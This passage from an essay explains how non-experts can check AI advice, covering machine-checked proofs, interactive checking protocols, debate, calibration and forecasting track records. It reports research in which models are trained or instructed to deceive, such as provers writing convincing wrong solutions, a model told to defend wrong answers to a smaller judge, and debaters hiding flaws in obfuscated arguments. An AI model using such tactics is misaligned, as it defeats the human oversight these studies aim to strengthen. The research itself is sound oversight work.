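These experiments may have had different results largely because participants could check different things. Kim and colleagues' participants could see that an explanation contradicted itself, but they couldn't tell whether its population figures were right without opening a link, and most never did, so the explanations mainly made Theta more persuasive. Warren and colleagues' participants had short documents in front of them and explanations that quoted the relevant words. People looking at the shop data could follow a subtraction. Participants in the exam experiment had nothing to consult, so they had to compare the reasons with each other and judge how the model's working read, which helped them only a little.

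Familiarity with the subject mattered too. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time without seeing any reasons. Those who said they couldn't solve it were right 47% of the time with the answer alone, 51% with one-sided reasons, 57% with two-sided reasons and 59% with the full reasoning. Some of these subgroups were very small, so the order of the last two means little.

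The lease combines all of these situations. The owner can compare the rent with the draft lease on the same screen, as participants did with verdicts and documents in Warren and colleagues' study. The break-even calculation is like the shop data if the assistant shows each step. With the sales forecast, the owner is most like the students with the exam problems.

Even that comparison is generous to two-sided reasons, because every question in these experiments had a known answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, good sources existed for all the questions, and the researchers had picked links that mostly contained accurate information. A wrong answer to an exam problem also contains a mistake that a good enough critic could find, whereas a sales forecast can turn out wrong even when the reasoning was sound, for example because a nearby office closes two years later. The case against signing may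 then look no stronger for a lease that fails than for one that succeeds, and the likelihood ratio for two-sided reasons could be well below 1.44.

Researchers could measure it by repeating the exam experiment with old business decisions whose results are now known, using a model that hadn't learned those results in training. Until someone does, the bakery owner has good reason to ask for both sides, since asking takes little effort and may turn up something to check. But if the case for signing seems stronger, the owner should be only slightly more confident in it.

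## Checking an argument step by step

In those experiments, people seemed to judge answers best when they could check something for themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to verify.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that the maze has a solution, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. An explanation that people can check helps even when the system is usually wrong. Suppose a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and the AI system does so only 10% of the time. If the system's explanations always let the person recognise a right answer, the person will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 =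 82% of the time.

Many explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which is less useful for checking that answer. A system that calls a film review positive may highlight the praise that influenced it, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible. Drawing a route to one exit doesn't always help either. Fok and Weld expect that people checking which of three exits is closest would need to see the shortest route to each. An argument for signing the lease has the same weakness if the bakery owner could also extend the first shop, because it covers only one option.

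Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanation let them check the AI's answer. They also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three they did just as well when given only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

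Fok and Weld's own paper contains the best counterexample to their view. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. The explanation improves the decision without showing whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld reply that such obvious mistakes are rare, since a system can be wrong for a plausible reason. The diagnosis could also be right despite the bad reason, and the doctor still has to read the scan.

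That reply supports a weaker claim, that explanations *rarely* help without making the answer easier to verify. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, the contradictions about Brazil's population seem to have helped in a similar way to the mark on the scan. Fok and Weld could count these cases as partial verification, since they treat verification as a matter of degree. But if every explanation that helps counts as verification, their claim can't be wrong and no longer predicts anything.

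### Machine-checked proof

The easiest arguments to verify are those a computer can check. In a formal language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program confirms that it does. The reader doesn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but finding one may take very long. The hypothesis is that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

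Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the hypothesis was "toast". He hadn't verified the proof himself, but OpenAI had supplied a Lean version, Anthropic had published its own refutation, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs. Lean had also checked Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". An owner who understood only some parts of an argument for signing a lease would have little reason to accept its conclusion, but partial understanding matters much less when a machine has checked the proof.

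### What readers still have to trust

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Another post on the same blog, *AI, Math, the document-drop* (2026), treats a mismatch in meaning as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended result and found it correct, though its bound on the running time is slightly weaker than the paper's.

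Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it wouldn't give a company faster scheduling software, so readers can draw the wrong practical conclusion even from a correct proof.

The checker can also have faults. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. When asked for a piece of text from an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while its compiled code gave the whole text. The two results contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug wasn't in the kernel, Lean's core checking program, and the developers fixed it within days. Users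 could also have noticed the problem by asking Lean to list the proof's assumptions, which included an extra one about trusting compiled code.

A machine check of a theorem doesn't necessarily show that the written proof people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof used the wrong factors. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT produced one with the right factors. Lean accepted that version, but the written proof was still wrong.

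They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's much longer proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean version proves. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. *FaithSieve* (2026) identifies the same danger in systems that check proofs one step at a time, since a powerful prover may reach the goal in another way and miss an error in the original step.

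An assistant could mislead the bakery owner in the same way. It might run a program that correctly calculates the cost of the lease, mark the answer "verified", and then give an explanation that wrongly leaves out the service charge.

### A protocol for checking by hand

Most of a lease recommendation can't be written in Lean, because phrases such as "suits a bakery" have no formal definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what people can learn by checking parts of an argument themselves. In its example, an assistant claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and asks the assistant for the relevant entries. If they show that Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim is false, however well the assistant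 defends it.

Their protocol works like this:

1. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed. If the assistant revises the claim, the review starts again.
2. In each round, the user chooses a check, the assistant supplies the details, and the user carries it out. Requests for clarification are allowed but don't count as evidence.
3. If a check fails, the user rejects the claim.
4. Each passed check adds evidence, and the user accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.
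5. If the user runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim, though it may still be true.

How much evidence a passed check adds depends on how easily a false claim could pass it. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the user does the check correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the user does so. If every botched check counts as a pass, which is the worst case, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

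q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. To accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, a user would wait until the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this protocol. According to the soundness theorem, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below the chosen limit whatever the assistant says, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. This holds for much the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The theorem assumes that the limits q and c hold in every round, whatever conversation came before. It doesn't assume that the assistant is honest or that the rounds are independent.

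The completeness theorem concerns true claims. It assumes that the assistant is honest and gives an adequate answer in each round with at least some known probability a. It also assumes that a true claim never fails when the answer is adequate and the user checks it correctly, and that enough evidence can build up before the rounds run out. If c is the minimum probability that the user checks correctly, the chance of accepting the claim is at least the product of a × c over all the rounds. With a and c both at 99%, ten rounds give at least 0.98^10, or about 82%. More checks protect the user against false claims but make the user more likely to reject a true one.

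### How many checks are enough

Suppose an assistant advises an owner to sign an agreement and supports the advice with a 100-step financial plan. The owner wants at most a 5% chance of missing a plan in which at least 10% of the steps are faulty. The owner checks steps picked at random, and the same step may be picked more than once. If the owner always recognises a faulty step, such a plan has at most a 90% chance of passing each check. Its chance of passing every check is at most about 5.2% after 28 checks and 4.7% after 29, so 29 checks are enough.

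Suppose the owner also wrongly finds fault with 1% of good steps. A flawless plan passes all 29 checks about 75% of the time (0.99^29). The owner could fix most of this by rechecking any step that seems wrong. If the second check is just as reliable and its errors are independent of the first's, only 0.01% of good steps fail both, and a flawless plan passes 99.7% of the time.

A single mistake is much harder to find. If only one of the 100 steps is faulty, 29 random checks will miss it about 75% of the time, and the owner would need 299 checks to bring that below 5%. Checking all 100 steps once would be quicker. Single mistakes are common in some kinds of argument. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed students' proofs and found that incorrect ones often had only one or a few wrong steps. One wrong step can ruin a financial plan, for example by treating a monthly rent as quarterly.

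It therefore makes sense for the owner to start with the steps that matter most or look most doubtful. The soundness theorem can still apply if the owner also checks some steps at random. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of being on a random step, and the owner does 99% of checks correctly. If the owner accepts a plan only after about 60 checks have all passed, a plan with at least 10% faulty steps has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. The checks on steps the owner chooses may well find mistakes sooner, but nobody can say in advance how often.

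Neither method reveals what the plan leaves out, such as a competitor opening across the road. The conference organiser avoids this problem by listing every requirement from the schedule, so every conflict breaks at least one.

### What happened in simulations

Zhang and colleagues report tests of the protocol in simulations, but not on people. In the simulations, one language model gave an answer with supporting claims, and another could challenge, accept or reject it. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are sets of very hard academic questions.

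| Questions | Answering and checking models | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.4% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |
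| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |

The two highest ratios are far better than what people achieved in the experiments with sources and explanations, although the tasks were different. The third is weak evidence because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only eight wrong answers. On the harder exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A bakery owner could make the same mistake by questioning only the simple parts of a market analysis.

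The checking models also chose their own questions and applied no evidence threshold, so these results don't test the theorems. People may find the checks hard too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

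### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe one method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

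The researchers then trained models against each other. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "prover" sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes wrong solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds, they retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the prover's latest attempts to fool it. The verifier became harder to fool. The solutions that were meant to be correct became more accurate and stayed about as easy for people to judge as before training.

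The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be right. This loss of accuracy is known as the "legibility tax". The deceptive solutions also became subtler, and people seemed to find them harder to spot, though that part of the study had design flaws.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve the problem. The other, a "translator", rewrites the solution in a form a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in roughly the original way. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

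A translator could be useful for advice because the assistant wouldn't have to reason in a way the owner can follow. But it would need careful training, because making wrong answers more convincing would make things worse. Kim and Lee rewarded their translator for being convincing only when the solver's answer was correct. They could do this because every problem had a known answer, unlike a five-year sales forecast.

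### Debate and the single adviser

An owner who questions one assistant is using what researchers call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a less capable judge asks questions. In debate, the main alternative, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of the judge and can respond to each other. There was no such exchange in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, where one model wrote the reasons for both sides.

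Early results for debate were mixed. In a 2022 study by Parrish and others, cited by Kirchner and colleagues, debate didn't make human judges more accurate when they had limited time. According to Zhang and colleagues, three other groups found in 2023 and 2024 experiments that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

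These results favour debate more than ordinary use would, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Much of this research also used questions about a fictional story, where debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. The bakery owner can quote from a lease, but no text describes the shop's future.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues tested a single dishonest adviser. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and told it to defend wrong answers instead. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

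The same judge had accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on these questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because honest mistakes happen mostly on difficult questions, where the judge is also likely to struggle. But those are the mistakes an owner should expect from an assistant that is trying to help.

### Arguments too complicated to fault

A flaw can be hard to find in a debate, just as a single mistake is hard to find among 100 steps. A dishonest debater can break a simple question into many difficult ones and hide a flaw among them. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the argument fails, so the judge has no reason to reject it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose without anyone planning it in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

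Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues offer a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025, revised July 2026). One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability of being true, without finding the flaw. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate a mistake, the estimator wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover.

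"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a way to break its argument into smaller claims whose probabilities can change slightly without changing the conclusion. The method rejects correct arguments that can't be broken down this way, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

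Suppose the case for signing depends on ten independent claims all being true. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, the case has a 60% chance of holding. At 90% each, that falls to 35%, so a small disagreement about how likely each claim is reverses the advice. If any six of the ten were enough, the chance would be above 99% at either level. The owner should be suspicious of an argument that needs every claim to be true, even if no single claim looks wrong.

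These mathematical results are about how to train AI systems and don't show how well people would judge such debates. The paper also illustrates how easily experts can miss a flaw, because the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected it.

### What the bakery owner can check

The owner can check the arithmetic and anything that comes from a document, such as the rent or the council's footfall count. The owner can also use the first shop's accounts to check whether a second one would need 150 customers on a Saturday. The owner doesn't need to sample these steps at random, because there are few enough to check them all.

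The owner can repeat the calculation of how likely success has to be, but how heavily to count losses is the owner's value judgment, which nobody else can check.

The owner can also check whether a small change in one estimate would change the advice. If 2.5% of passers-by buy something, instead of the 2% the assistant guessed, the shop gets the customers it needs and the advice not to sign reverses, even if every other step is correct.

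Breaking that guess into smaller steps may not make it easier to check. The assistant could estimate the share of passers-by who are hungry, the share who like bread and the share who don't already have a favourite bakery, then multiply the three. The owner could confirm the multiplication, but would have three guesses to check instead of one.

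## Track records and stated confidence

The bakery owner can't check the assistant's guess that 2% of passers-by will buy something, but somebody could check how often similar guesses by the assistant turn out to be right. A good enough record might justify trusting the next guess, even if the assistant gives no source or explanation.

### Why a record might be enough

Alvin Goldman lists track records among five kinds of evidence a novice can use. He had earlier proposed reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. For example, people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone knew how a retina works.

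The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to the view that a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it. He imagined Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but his belief seems irrational. A measured track record avoids this objection because a user who has seen it has evidence that the process is reliable.

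In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London similarly argued that where medical theories are shaky, it is more important to test whether something works than to explain why. He was replying to critics who said doctors should avoid AI systems that can't explain their diagnoses, even accurate ones. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that explanations have sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would stop the cancer coming back, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

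One reply is that doctors may get better results from a slightly less accurate system if they can tell when it is wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI systems. Whether they do will depend on the task, as it did in the experiments on explanations.

London also discusses a system that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The predictions were accurate for patients who got the usual care but would have been dangerous to use for deciding who needed intensive care. London concludes that regulators should restrict each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on.

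### Calibration and the Brier score

An adviser is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence says. Of all the shops to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% should succeed. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how close forecasts come to what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

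Suppose four advisers each assess the same 100 second shops, of which 60 succeed.

| Adviser's forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every shop | Yes | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50 shops (45 succeed) and 30% for the rest (15 succeed) | Yes | 0.15 |
| 100% for those same 50 shops and 0% for the rest | No | 0.20 |
| 90% for every shop | No | 0.33 |

The first adviser always states the base rate, the share of all such shops that succeed. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are the same for a shop beside a busy station as for one in a dead end. With the earlier figures of £60,000 gained from success and £90,000 lost from failure, a risk-neutral owner who signs at 60% will break even on average, so this advice gives no reason to sign or refuse. An owner who signs only when the second adviser says 90% will make £45,000 on average.

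*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a method from 1973, by Allan Murphy, that separates these two qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Resolution measures how well the adviser tells cases apart. The second adviser's two groups have success rates of 90% and 30%, each 30 percentage points from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and its score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. The third adviser sorts the shops equally well, but exaggerating makes its score 0.05 worse.

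The Brier score also rewards honesty, which training on people's approval is not guaranteed to do. An adviser who believes that a shop has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain, where lower is better.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how they behave when they don't know a fact. The test consists of hard factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of those it doesn't get right. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest rate on the leaderboard in the firm's *All evaluations*.

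Suppose two models with these rates each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first also gives about 24 wrong answers, so just over 70% of its answers are right. The second gives one or two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. A user who can't check the answers has much better reason to trust an answer from the second model, although both give the same number of right answers.

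Models have improved quickly on this test. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but scores 46 because it also gives more wrong answers than Carbon.

Developers' own figures can be very different. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. These figures are compatible with the 59% because Artificial Analysis uses deliberately hard questions and leaves out the ones the model gets right. Users can therefore learn little from a rate unless they know which questions it covers.

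Declining to answer doesn't help the owner much with the lease, and neither does a strict citation rule. The owner needs an assistant that makes forecasts with probabilities attached, and whose past probabilities have proved accurate.

### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting tournaments test stated confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In 2024, the best language models were no better than the public. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores, where lower is better, from the ForecastBench benchmark. Superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best model without access to other people's forecasts 0.136. A 2025 study by Nel, cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), found that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and that most would have done better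 by stating the base rate.

AI systems have since caught up or come close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that they were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). These systems are usually ordinary models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

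In the newest results, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had led by about 20 points.

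Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models on 104 football matches. Combining their forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models mostly agreed. An owner who asks several assistants about the lease should expect a similarly small benefit.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can forecast public events about as well as skilled people. They are weaker evidence that they can forecast one bakery's sales over five years, because most tournament questions have answers within months and usually have relevant news coverage.

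### What users think the model knows

A model's internal confidence may be a good guide to whether its answer is right, but its response may not convey that confidence to users. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 participants and three models that are now old. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

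The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only 59% to 60% for the confidence of participants who read the usual explanations. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

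Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations, typically around 100 words, and 57% when the model gave only its answer and its stated confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then selected cases from their existing data in which the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when confidence was low. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used an assistant that worked this way, and another study found that hedged wording did not expose errors. Participants also didn't answer more questions correctly themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

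Doubt about a forecast is useful to the bakery owner even without a better forecast, because it might be a reason to ask the landlord for a break clause. But if the owner judges the assistant's confidence by the length of its analysis, a long, detailed answer could remove that doubt for no good reason.

### A record that earns less supervision

Utah is testing whether an AI system can earn trust in stages. Since October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of review by physicians. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains, they work like this:

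1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that Utah isn't endorsing the technology. Utah has relaxed some of its own rules for a year, though a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology questioned whether federal law allows the arrangement.

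In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That rate might not meet Legion's targets, but choosing a new treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one.

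Some people doubt that staged review is safe enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend a third pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) points out that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the system had to prove safe in each phase before moving to the next.

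Like random checks on an argument, such records can detect common mistakes but often miss rare ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 55% chance of not occurring among the first 600. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it, and two advisers can agree on a treatment that doesn't work.

Even so, acne suits this approach well because there are many similar patients, the system has few options, and anyone can see within months whether the skin has cleared. An assistant's forecast for a second bakery has none of these advantages.

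### Choosing which record applies

A track record covers a class of questions, and the main objection to relying on one is that somebody has to decide which class a new question belongs to. Suppose an assistant has made many predictions about whether a business would meet its sales target, and someone has counted how many were right.

| Class of forecasts | Right | Plausible range for the true rate |
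|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 78% to 82% |
| Bakeries | 26 of 40 (65%) | 48% to 79% |
| Second bakeries in market towns | 3 of 6 (50%) | 12% to 88% |

The new shop belongs to all three classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but here the narrowest class has only six forecasts and the broadest mostly covers other kinds of business. Reliabilists have the same problem, because the process behind the forecast could be described as "answering questions", "forecasting" or "forecasting bakery sales", and each may have a different success rate. A developer could also advertise the success rate of whichever class looks best.

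Even a large set of predictions of one narrow kind may not support firm conclusions. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the best model's Brier score was 0.497, compared with 0.498 for bookmakers' odds, but 104 matches were too few to show that any of the seven models was better than any other.

Advice without a source may also be of a kind whose accuracy no one has measured. Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened, and few people publish the results of decisions such as opening a second shop.

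The owner could build a small record by giving the assistant the first shop's accounts up to a certain date and asking it to predict takings for each of the next 20 weeks, for which the owner already has the figures. Each prediction would be a range that the assistant is 80% sure of. If the ranges really are 80% ranges, about 16 should contain the true figure, and there is only a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will. If the assistant is overconfident and its ranges are right only half the time, that chance is 87%. Private accounts are better for this than famous past events, which the model may have learned about in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research showing that telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't make it forecast as if it didn't know.

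A test like this could show that the assistant's ranges are too narrow, which would be a good reason to distrust its forecast for the new shop. Passing would be weaker evidence in its favour, because next week's takings at an established bakery can be predicted mostly from last week's, and the new shop has no past takings to use.

Later outcomes can provide some of the missing evidence. If developers asked owners to report back, they could eventually score thousands of forecasts about new shops. But a five-year forecast takes five years to score, and by then developers will have replaced the model that made it. The record would still be some evidence about the newer models if they forecast in a similar way. It wouldn't show how heavily an owner should count losses.

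## Testing whether reasons track correctness

A track record shows how often an assistant is right, but not whether its reasons help readers notice when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure error verifiability, the degree to which a rationale lets a reader tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Error verifiability is different from helping people predict a model's answers, which explanations did in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

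### A balanced measure

The measure uses questions with known answers. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the rationale, and then a rater judges it with the rationale. The truth and the first judgement together sort the answers into four cells:

| Cell | The answer is | First judgement | What a good rationale does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error | Wrong | Accepted | Exposes the mistake |
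| Caught error | Wrong | Rejected | Leaves the mistake visible |
| Doubted truth | Right | Rejected | Shows that the answer is right |
| Recognised truth | Right | Accepted | Doesn't raise false doubts |

Each cell's score is the share of correct judgements among those made with the rationale. The overall score is the plain average of the four cell scores, however many answers each cell contains.

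Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time without reading the rationales. On the balanced measure, this rater scores 1 in both cells for right answers and 0 in both cells for wrong ones, which averages 0.5. A rater who ignores the rationales and repeats every first judgement also scores 0.5.

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the rationales helped, because people who judge an answer twice may correct some careless mistakes the second time even if they skip the rationale. Comparing two kinds of rationale using the same raters is safer than drawing strong conclusions from a single score.

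### Accurate models whose mistakes are hard to catch

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions about mathematics and general knowledge, using three small AI models as raters. The more accurate models tended to score lower. These are the results for two of them on school mathematics problems:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 77.9% | 95.9% |
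| Missed errors | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| Caught errors | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| Doubted truths | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| Recognised truths | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Overall score | 0.804 | 0.569 |

After seeing the rationale, raters rejected only 7% of the wrong DeepSeek-V3 answers they had first accepted. If the cells are weighted equally, raters accepted 93% of Llama's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures are 97% and 83%, a ratio of about 1.2. A user would still do better with DeepSeek-V3 because so few of its answers are wrong, but its rationales do little to help the user find the wrong ones.

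Some of this gap may come from the questions. A strong model makes few mistakes to study, and those are mostly on hard problems, where raters struggle too. Sorting answers by the first judgement accounts for some of this difficulty but probably not all of it. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on competition mathematics, where it answered 90% of the questions correctly and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

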